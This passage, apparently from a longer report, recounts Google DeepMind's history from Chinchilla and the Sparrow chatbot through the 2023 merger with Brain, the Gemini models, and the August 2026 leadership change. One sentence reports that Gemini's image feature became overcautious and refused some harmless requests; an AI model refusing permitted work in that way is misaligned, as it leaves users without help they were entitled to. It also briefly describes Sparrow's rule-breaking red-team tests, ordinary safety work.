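| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

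DeepMind tested the finding by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and the other large models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

A smaller model also costs less to run, which matters greatly for a product with many users. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter ignores that cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest error only for a given training budget, and that developers now often train small models on far more text to make them cheap to use. Chinchilla was therefore valuable to anyone planning a commercial chatbot, including Google's competitors. Hassabis later said that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether to publish the result, and that one reason for publishing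 was that others already knew of the effect.

Sparrow was a chatbot built from Chinchilla. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) began with a prompt that showed the model how a good assistant behaves. They then paid participants to choose the best of several replies and, in a separate task, to try to make the chatbot break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats or financial advice, and record whether it had. The researchers trained networks to predict both kinds of judgement and used the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of the points used in an Atari game.

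Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it used for an answer. When it gave evidence, participants judged the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

### Why DeepMind had not released a chatbot

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who led the work on Sparrow, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had held the model back because of its biases and other flaws. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed to be expanded substantially before real-world use. DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept" and presented it as a step towards safer AGI.

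ChatGPT also had flaws, but OpenAI released it anyway. Hassabis told a Swiss newspaper that he knew such systems well but was surprised by the public's reaction (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, which was tolerable in entertainment but not in medical advice.

DeepMind's way of rewarding its researchers may also have mattered. *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, a 2026 newsletter essay, quotes an early 2023 interview with a former DeepMind researcher. He said that promotion depended on being the first or last author of a paper, which encouraged speculative projects with two or three people. Projects with 50 people were unheard of, he said, until large language models. He also said that OpenAI had dropped this system of credit and hired strong engineers who had often never published an AI paper. This is one person's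 view, and the essay doesn't indicate that he had worked at OpenAI. Gopher's 80 authors are consistent with his account, because he named large language models as the exception.

Google had its own reasons for caution. Its researchers had built a chatbot called LaMDA, which Google presented in 2021 but did not release. The same essay cites LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, who said executives feared embarrassing or dangerous answers and doubted people would want a chatbot that was often wrong. DeepMind's restraint was therefore consistent with Google's, and there is no sign that either held the other back.

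### The "code red" and Bard

In December 2022, Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, much of it from links beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on a link. Google could therefore lose advertising revenue even if it built a better chatbot and kept all its users.

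Pichai had changed the work of many groups at Google, according to a memo and a recording obtained by the newspaper. The company moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products in time for a conference expected in May. A follow-up in January, carried by the Deccan Herald, described plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of the search engine with chatbot features. Google's founders also got involved again, and Sergey Brin was soon coming to work three or four times a week, according to Fortune (2026).

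The January report attributed the code red to Pichai himself. According to Search Engine Journal, he later denied issuing one but accepted that others might have used the phrase in emails. The reassignments show how seriously Google took the threat, whoever used the phrase.

The departments that Grant and Metz named belonged to Google, but DeepMind was also under pressure. In her interview, published on 6 February 2023, Fulterer wrote that it was now up to Hassabis and his staff to produce Google's answer to ChatGPT. Hassabis would not give a date, but he hinted that the product would draw on Google's store of organised knowledge and cite its sources, as Sparrow could.

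Google announced Bard, rather than Sparrow, as its answer the same day. Pichai presented it as an experimental service that ran on LaMDA, according to Fortune (2023). Bard opened to users in March. Pichai soon compared it to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars and said Google was moving it to some of its more capable PaLM models, The Decoder reported. PaLM was another family of language models from Google's own researchers. A small model had been a reasonable choice for the launch, since Google might have had to pay for hundreds of millions of queries a day.

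In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) repeated Hassabis's statement that DeepMind would release its own chatbot, Sparrow, more widely that year, but Sparrow never became a public product. For a few months, Alphabet was paying for two competing lines of language models, Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind and LaMDA and PaLM at Google, and two chatbots built on them.

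### The merger of April 2023

In its February earnings report, Alphabet had already moved DeepMind out of "Other Bets", its category for businesses with less immediate impact, and into its corporate costs. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Alphabet attributed the change to the growing use of DeepMind's technology in its other businesses.

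On 20 April Pichai announced that DeepMind and Brain would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In his message to staff, *Google DeepMind*, he argued that combining the two teams, backed by Google's computing resources, would significantly speed up progress. He said the unit would develop general AI systems through research that would help power Google's next products.

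Hassabis told his staff much the same that day, but said more about AGI. He wrote that the unit needed more speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions, and promised that it would work closely with Google's product teams (Google DeepMind, 2023). Neither man mentioned ChatGPT. That July, Hassabis discussed the merger on a podcast, The Verge's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. The programme's introduction attributed the decision to Pichai and linked it to ChatGPT and to the threat from Microsoft, which had put OpenAI's models into its search engine, Bing. Hassabis has since been more open about the commercial motive, telling Fortune (2026) that Google had to risk disrupting its own search business because otherwise somebody else would.

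The merger is the clearest case so far in which direct management created an obligation, because Pichai announced it and set the new unit's purpose. Hassabis may well have wanted it too, since it gave him control of Google's other main AI laboratory. He wrote that he had spent months coordinating with Pichai, Dean and another Google executive, James Manyika.

### Who ran the new unit

Brain had been part of Google Research, under Jeff Dean. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined the research leadership under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including quantum computing, privacy and health.

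Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Pichai called this an elevated role, in which Dean would help lead the most important AI projects, starting with a series of models that could handle more than text. But two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Dean had more influence over a single project but less over staff.

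The unit also got a Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the direction of its research. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Shane Legg from DeepMind were to choose the board's members together with Dean and Ghahramani from Google. Formally, DeepMind's leaders had taken over Brain, but Pichai had set the unit's first big project, and it was the kind that Brain's staff were used to.

### Two laboratories, one model

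The merger's main effect on compute was probably to concentrate it. DeepMind had trained Gopher on Google's TPU chips, so it did not need a merger to use them. But two laboratories that each trained a large model had to divide the available chips. If each had the same amount of compute, pooling it would double the compute available for one model. By Chinchilla's rule, that model could be about 1.4 times as large and learn from about 1.4 times as much text as either separate model.

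Hassabis gave a similar explanation three years later. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) summarises him as attributing the faster pace to the combination of Brain's compute and DeepMind's research culture. He also spoke of bringing together talent from around the company and pushing in one direction.

The two groups' code was less of an obstacle than it might have been, because both already used JAX, a numerical computing system from Google. Rae and colleagues wrote Gopher's training software with JAX and Haiku, DeepMind's own library for building neural networks on top of JAX. James Bradbury, the first-named developer of JAX, is one of Gopher's authors. For Gemini, Google used JAX together with Pathways, its system for running one program across thousands of chips. DeepMind's engineers still had to adopt some unfamiliar tools.

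Habits were probably harder to change. When the merger was announced, The Next Web noted that the laboratories had become rivals within Google. Researchers who had built their careers on small projects and first authorship now had to work on parts of a very large one. Google credited its Gemini report to the whole team, with hundreds of contributors, so researchers could no longer get the first-author credit that the former DeepMind researcher described.

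Hassabis had to adjust as well. He told Fulterer that his "research soul" was a bit disappointed that the solution to language was so inelegant, since it came down to more compute and data. But it gave the best results, so Google would build on it. DeepMind had come late to this approach because of its own research choices, whether or not its product work had also slowed it down.

### Support and fear among the staff

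In November 2023, *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reported former employees' views of the change. One research scientist had left partly because he doubted his fundamental research would continue once Google asked for more commercial impact. A former employee who had worked with the ethics team recalled DeepMind originally hiring academics on the understanding that they would only do research and not have to make money.

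Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at DeepMind and worked on Gopher, confirmed that morale was low among some of the researchers furthest from products. DeepMind had asked them to recreate a university inside a company, and their work was no longer the priority. He still thought the change was right. He said Google had never moved faster, and that he would have been more worried if it had kept its main focus on open-ended research.

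Two former researchers had the opposite complaint to the research scientist's, that Google had turned towards products too slowly. Arthur Mensch, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, said he had left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Mistral, the company he co-founded, released a language model three months after it started. The other researcher left to start a company because a large listed firm worried too much about releasing anything imperfect.

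Smith counted 16 former DeepMind employees who had started companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. The increase doesn't show that the merger drove them out, because investors were eager to fund AI companies and recruiters were offering DeepMind's researchers salaries of $700,000 or more. Those who left were also more likely than those who stayed to be unhappy with the laboratory or to have had a better offer.

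On the product side, some of Google's workers were demoralised by the rush to catch up with ChatGPT and said that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to do so, according to Alba and Love. Later that year, The Information found a more divided mood on Bard, where the faster pace startled some of the staff and invigorated others. The team had grown to several hundred people, work on a feature that might once have taken three months took a week, and legal reviews could be finished in a day.

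### Gemini 1.0

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Like Gopher, it was a Transformer that predicted tokens, but its developers trained it on text, images, sound and video together. A common alternative was to train separate networks for language and images and connect them afterwards. Gemini's software converted pictures and sound into sequences that could be placed between pieces of text, and a single network learned from the mixture. Gemini could therefore use a diagram to help interpret the sentence beside it, or respond to a recording without first transcribing it and losing the speaker's tone.

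Gemini came in three sizes, each for a different kind of product:

| Size | Designed for | First product |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra | The most difficult tasks | Bard Advanced, a paid chatbot planned for 2024 |
| Pro | A wide range of tasks at lower cost | Bard |
| Nano | Running on a phone | Google's Pixel 8 Pro |

Nano ran on the phone itself, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. It had two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google stored each parameter in four bits, so the smaller version took up about 0.9 gigabytes and the larger about 1.6. Google trained Nano partly by having it imitate larger Gemini models, much as DeepMind had used a slow WaveNet to train a fast one.

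Google used Hoffmann and colleagues' method from the Chinchilla work to decide how much text the largest Gemini models needed. It trained the smaller ones on much more text than the method recommends, to get better answers from models that take little computing power to run. Before the launch, Smith had expected Gemini to include problem-solving techniques from AlphaGo. Google used reinforcement learning from people's ratings, as DeepMind had for Sparrow, but its description of Gemini 1.0 does not include AlphaGo's search through possible moves.

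Pro did better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on many but not all of the tests Google published, according to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. So a year after ChatGPT's launch, Google's main chatbot had roughly caught up with the free version. Ultra was the competitor to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, but Google held Ultra back for more safety testing. Google released it in February 2024 as part of a $20-a-month subscription, the same price as the paid version of ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024).

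Google's best-known claim for Ultra was a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two models were tested differently. Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question and used the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the same procedure. Its 86.4% came from the standard version of the test, with five worked examples, on which Ultra scored 83.7%. These results put Google level with OpenAI's best model at the time, or close to it.

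DeepMind did the research behind WaveNet and MuZero before adapting it for Google's products, and it could have stopped at the research. Gemini was both its largest research project and a Google product. The need to fit a model on a phone or serve millions of Bard users affected how large the models were and how long they trained. A list of Gemini's contributors can't show how many researchers DeepMind had lent to Google, as it roughly could for Maps and YouTube, because the same people were doing the laboratory's central research and building Google's chatbot.

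## DeepMind takes over Google's AI products, 2024 to 2026

For its first eighteen months, Google DeepMind built the Gemini models while other parts of Google ran the products that used them. The chatbot, which Google renamed from Bard to Gemini in February 2024, belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division behind Search, advertising and Maps. Google then moved one group after another into Hassabis's unit, which came to run both the chatbot and the tools outside developers use to build on Gemini.

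### The image failure of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave the chatbot a feature that could draw people, using Google DeepMind's image model Imagen 2. Users soon got absurd results, such as Nazi soldiers drawn as Black people, which bdnews24 (2025) counts among the embarrassments of Google's rush to catch up with OpenAI. Within three weeks, Google had stopped the chatbot from drawing people.

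Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Knowledge & Information at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range makes no sense. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

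Raghavan described the chatbot as a product separate from Google's underlying models. Hassabis made much the same distinction in early March, according to The Information. He told his staff that they built the technology but that others at Google put it in front of billions of users, and he promised better communication across the company. This was accurate and spared DeepMind some of the blame, but the arrangement was also a weakness because the people who had built the models did not decide what the public would get.

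Pichai told Google's staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". Michigan Public (2024) reported that he promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

### The models and the app move to DeepMind

The first structural changes came in April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's model-building teams would join Google DeepMind. He wanted to concentrate the most compute-intensive work in one place and give product teams a single point of access to the models they built on. Google Research kept its work on quantum computing, algorithms, the foundations of machine learning and applied science, so some long-term research stayed outside DeepMind.

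Some AI safety and fairness teams also moved from Google Research to DeepMind, to be closer to where the models were built. Others had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety team. Pichai said Google was standardising its requirements for launching AI features and investing more in red-teaming. These measures closely matched what he had promised after the image failure, although he did not mention the failure in April.

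Six months later, on 17 October 2024, Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Sissie Hsiao led the team. Pichai expected the move to improve feedback between the teams, put new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when its developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This is easier to do well with knowledge of what users ask for and where the answers disappoint them, and the app team was well placed to tell the developers.

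Google kept some of its AI products outside DeepMind. The Assistant teams that worked on phones and home devices went to the Platforms & Devices division. Search stayed in Knowledge & Information, where Nick Fox replaced Raghavan, who became Google's chief technologist.

Hassabis may have asked for the app, DeepMind's largest product obligation. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded more control after the image failure and won it. The Information had already described control as what he wanted most, and bdnews24 wrote in 2025 that he had more control over Alphabet's AI efforts than at the time of the early embarrassments.

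The transfers gave Hassabis more control, but the evidence that he demanded them is weak. Constantin was writing two years later, while explaining why he had stepped back. Pichai cited speed and efficiency, and he had been simplifying Google's structure since before the image failure. Perhaps both men wanted the change, Hassabis because he was tired of answering for other people's launches and Pichai because he wanted new models to reach users sooner.

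### Developer tools and a chief AI architect

On 9 January 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, announced that his team and the Gemini Developer API team were moving to DeepMind too. AI Studio is a website where programmers can try out Gemini models, and the API lets their own software send requests to a model. Kilpatrick said the move would speed up the path from research to developers, according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*.

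The laboratory now dealt directly with millions of customers. In May 2025, Google (2025) reported that more than 7 million developers were building with Gemini and more than 400 million people were using the Gemini app each month. Companies could also use Gemini through Google Cloud's Vertex AI service, where usage had grown 40-fold in a year.

Josh Woodward had already replaced Hsiao as head of the app in April (9to5Google, 2025). He continued to run Google Labs, which makes experimental products, including NotebookLM, a popular tool that can turn documents into a podcast-like conversation. Woodward came from product development, so DeepMind was now using product managers as well as researchers to run its consumer business.

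On 11 June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in 2012, worked on WaveNet and become chief technology officer. Pichai wanted him to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", according to a memo quoted in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025). Kavukcuoglu had already been working with product leaders for some months. He also briefed people around Google on what future models would probably be able to do, so they could plan products before the models were ready.

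He kept his job at DeepMind but moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and reported directly to Pichai in his new post, so in effect he had two bosses. Earlier transfers had put product teams under Hassabis, whereas this one gave Pichai direct access to the executive in charge of DeepMind's technology. Four people interviewed for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) said that some of DeepMind's other leaders lost influence over Gemini in the following months as Kavukcuoglu became the central figure.

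### Gemini 3 and Brin's intervention

For a while the new arrangement seemed to work very well. Nano Banana, an image generator and editor, brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days in September 2025, bdnews24 reported. Two months later Google released Gemini 3, which briefly overtook the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) found that the new models and deals, such as one to supply chips to Anthropic, had reassured investors. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. Alphabet's shares had risen about 65% by the end of 2025. Fortune credited Gemini 3 and Nano Banana, but both came out late enough in the year that other things probably contributed.

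Hassabis said that Google had regained the "shipping culture" of ten or fifteen years earlier, and he saw DeepMind as the "engine room" behind Google products such as Chrome and YouTube, according to Fortune. He had described the laboratory very differently in 2014.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon moved ahead again. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at an internal meeting and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to one person cited by Cai. Two people told Cai that Brin had made similar remarks over recent months, saying he wanted key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

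Brin no longer had an executive title, so he could not formally give orders at DeepMind, but he didn't need to because staff knew who he was. One of Cai's sources said that he used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas. Google had always put similar indirect pressure on DeepMind through its funding, but Brin was often there in person.

His priorities included work that was not purely commercial, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. If it worked, it would make Gemini a better product, but it is also about as close to AGI research as anything DeepMind has done.

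### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the work of running a product

At its annual developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) counts three missed deadlines in all. By August the delay had reached two months. Cai's sources said that in internal tests the model still lagged behind its rivals in areas such as coding, which some of DeepMind's engineers thought the company had neglected.

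When DeepMind was teaching programs to play Atari games, it could publish results whenever they were good enough, and nobody outside would have known about a six-month delay. But customers plan around a product's release date. After Google announced a date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, it could either release a model that would compare badly with its rivals' models or publicly miss the date. Meanwhile, it released three smaller Flash models. The strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

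A product also has to answer its users, which takes compute. By the formula in the Chinchilla work, training takes about 6 operations for every parameter and every token of training text. Running the finished model takes about 2 operations for every parameter and every token it reads or writes. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens processed for users, serving has used as much compute as training when

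2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, or T = 3 × D.

The Gemini app had 400 million users in May 2025. Suppose each averaged 2,000 tokens a day, using a model trained on 16 trillion tokens. The model would process 0.8 trillion tokens a day and reach 48 trillion, three times the amount it was trained on, after 60 days. The token counts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run. But a popular model can cost more to run than to train, which gives Google a strong reason to make small models like Flash.

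Google's AI chips, the TPUs, were in short supply, and DeepMind was competing for them with the rest of the company. Google Cloud rents computing power to outside customers and has deals with companies including Anthropic and Meta. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that computing power had become so valuable that Google's own researchers had to wait for access.

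Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue more bluntly that Google Cloud benefited in the short term from DeepMind's long-term failure. Two of Cai's sources said work such as coding was short of resources because computing capacity was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. If the sources are right, the computing capacity used to serve customers helped delay the next model, which those customers were waiting for.

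Product work also includes answering users' complaints. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, programmers objected when AI Studio stopped showing Gemini's detailed reasoning. A product manager for the Gemini API explained that Google had been releasing preview models as quickly as it could, to get developers' opinions early and improve each model before its full release. The manager also conceded that slow replies could look like silence. Previews give DeepMind information that it could not get from its own tests, but programmers build software on them, so a change that looks minor inside DeepMind can break someone's work.

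Google's products need different things from a model. Search has to answer quickly and cheaply, an Android phone has little memory, and a company that buys Gemini through Google Cloud wants it to behave the same way next month. Google has tried to reduce duplicated effort by having Search and other products share one agent harness, Antigravity, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. A harness is the software that carries out a model's commands, including its use of tools, and returns the results to it. Kilpatrick expects models to absorb most of that software within about a year. If he is right, work that product engineers do now would become part of training, which is DeepMind's job.

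### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced new leadership for the laboratory in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, a role he had held since the merger, and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of DeepMind to discover drugs with AI.

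Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody inherited the title of chief executive. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* quotes his responsibilities as Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the app and developer teams. He was therefore in charge of both the laboratory's research and the products that competed with it for staff and chips. Woodward continued to run the Gemini app and AI Studio alongside Google Labs, as his title in Google's *Featured authors* indicates.

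Four senior engineers and researchers announced the same day that they were leaving to found a company called Discovery Loop:

- Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had co-founded Google Brain, started the TPU programme and helped lead Gemini.
- Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at DeepMind, was another of Gemini's technical leaders.
- Quoc Le was a co-founder of Google Brain.
- Sanjay Ghemawat was a Google Fellow, a title that Google gives to about a dozen of its top technical staff.

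Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose stated purpose includes a public good. It aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and will supply its cloud computing. Dean told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that were not in its best financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He evidently thought this would be harder inside a company with public shareholders.

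Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's co-leads, had left in June, so Kavukcuoglu was the only one still at Google.

The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told the whole unit at a meeting that day-to-day work would stay the same, but that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Two people told Cai about the planned move, and Google declined to answer questions about it. The move would take no researchers or chips away from research, but it would make DeepMind more dependent on the rest of Google. It also reversed the pattern of the previous two years, when teams had moved into DeepMind.

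### Why Hassabis stepped back

Hassabis told staff in a message that the decision was his. He believed AGI was close and wanted time for "the big picture", which he could not have while running the unit. Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Google did not connect the change with any delay to its models (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

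*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor, gives a similar account based on two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said that nobody pushed him out, and that he had been handing Gemini and the consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's successful AI products.

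The *Financial Times* spoke to a dozen people and reported more friction. OODA Loop quotes the newspaper as describing a fundamental reordering that consolidated power in California as Google tried to make money from Gemini and catch its rivals. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says that Google's leaders were disappointed that Hassabis paid so little attention to commercial needs. One source of tension was his decision to make AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, freely available. AlphaFold won him a share of a Nobel Prize but brought Google little revenue. According to Cai, Hassabis's allies at Google had earlier denied that he neglected the business.

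Staff in London learned of the change at the end of their working day, and many were shocked. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google, and one called the change a small step in a longer trend. Another said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the area where people worked on Gemini, but that Brin was often there. Google's spokesperson disputed much of this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, that power was not shifting to California, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

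These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly agree that Hassabis had stopped managing Gemini well before August. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had begun handing over the job soon after starting the project in 2023. The Information concluded that the announcement didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind from day to day. If Hassabis no longer enjoyed the job, he could have left it willingly even if Google also preferred somebody else, and neither side would then have much reason to call it a dismissal.

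The disagreement about autonomy is harder to settle, but the formal changes support the staff more than the spokesperson. The new head of DeepMind works at Google's headquarters, has final say over DeepMind's major decisions and already held a second post that involves putting Gemini into Google's products. DeepMind may still have much freedom in its research, but that now depends on an executive with direct responsibility for Google's products.

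Alphabet also had strong financial reasons to want its AI laboratory to bring in revenue soon. In July it reported that quarterly revenue had risen 24% to $120 billion, but record spending on equipment had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004.

### Gemini 4

By the time of the reorganisation, Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4, its next-generation model. The most obvious weakness was coding, where Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the best. Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and in agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps.

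In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was delivering the plans for Gemini, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". One Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company felt the change of management would speed up AI development.

Gemini 4 is a poor test of that expectation because much of the work on it came before the change. Hassabis praised the model's progress in the message in which he gave up his post. Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini for more than a year, during which Google took the lead with Gemini 3 and then lost it. Brin had been pressing for faster work since at least April, and engineers told Nolan that coding was already a big focus at the lab. All of this would probably have helped Gemini 4 even if Hassabis had stayed.

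The new structure could still have helped with the last stages of the work. Four of Cai's sources blamed Google's bureaucracy for its slow releases, and a head with the final say could have shortened the arguments over when a model was ready. Senior people in Google Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu to settle their dispute with DeepMind over chips, and a settlement might have freed some chips for Gemini. A count of releases would be weak evidence of either effect, since Google released three Flash models around the time it was missing its dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

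Some people outside the company were much gloomier in August. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, had written that it was "so over" for the company, and some observers wondered whether it was leaving the race to build the best models. From interviews with seven people, Cai concluded instead that Google had made the changes to build the best model. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well even without the best model, because it has its own products, cloud service and chips. Losing Dean and Vinyals could matter more for later models than for Gemini 4, which was already in training when they left. Some of the leaders who left had let their staff do research not directly related to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects.

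## Did product work displace general-intelligence research?

Product work displaced AGI research at DeepMind only if the same people and chips would otherwise have gone to that research. Most critics of DeepMind's change of direction don't show this, because they compare the lab with its own past. They would need to compare it with a DeepMind that had done no product work, which nobody can observe.

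Suppose a parent company would pay for 700 researchers at a laboratory with no products. If the laboratory also makes products, the parent pays for 1,200 people, 400 of whom work on the products. The share of staff doing research is then 67% instead of 100%, and the researchers may well feel pushed aside, but there are 800 of them, 100 more than there would be without products. If the parent paid for only 900 people and 400 still worked on products, there would be 500 researchers, and product work would have displaced 200.

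The answer also depends on what counts as AGI research. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis calls it a narrow AI. A scientist who moves from AlphaFold to Gemini leaves the kind of work that made DeepMind famous but arguably moves closer to AGI. Disagreements about displacement are often about how to count that move.

### The years before the merger

Product work probably displaced little general-intelligence research before 2023, since only a few dozen people from DeepMind are known to have worked on the Play Store, Maps and YouTube projects. WaveNet is the strongest evidence of displacement, because most of its inventors also worked on the faster version for the Google Assistant and would presumably have spent that time on other research. DeepMind hired most of the applied division for applied work, so their projects are weaker evidence.

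DeepMind never published how it divided its compute. The final YouTube training run would have used very little compute compared with training a language model the size of Gopher. But product projects also needed many experimental runs, and nobody has reported how many.

Product work did not visibly harm DeepMind's publications. DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha that Smith quotes. It ranked behind only Meta and Google, and ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley. Citations measure influence on other researchers, not progress towards AGI, but a laboratory that had given up its research for products would not have ranked so high.

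The best-documented distraction for senior researchers was the campaign to leave Google, which arose from Google's ownership of DeepMind rather than from product work. Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

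### What staff said after 2023

Some current and former employees think products drew the laboratory away from its purpose. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024) had reported similar complaints. The reporters had interviewed about two dozen Google employees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Some researchers were frustrated by guidelines they felt were imposed from above, and two people described fatigue under the pressure. Hassabis said he was learning more about launching products, while the product teams were learning that generative AI behaves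 differently from ordinary technology.

This testimony is good evidence that the work changed and that some people disliked it, but much weaker evidence that fewer people were working on AGI, because the laboratory was also growing. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year. At that rate it would be 2.6 times as large after four years, so 60% of the staff could work on products and still leave as many people for research as at the start. However, DeepMind absorbed Google Brain and several other teams in those years. If Zeki counted them as growth, much of the increase was people who already worked for Google.

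The AlphaFold team is the most concrete case. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed that they had moved to Gemini projects and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Others went to Isomorphic Labs. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that almost a quarter had left DeepMind. Zeki gives a much higher figure, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors, possibly because it counted a different group or a longer period.

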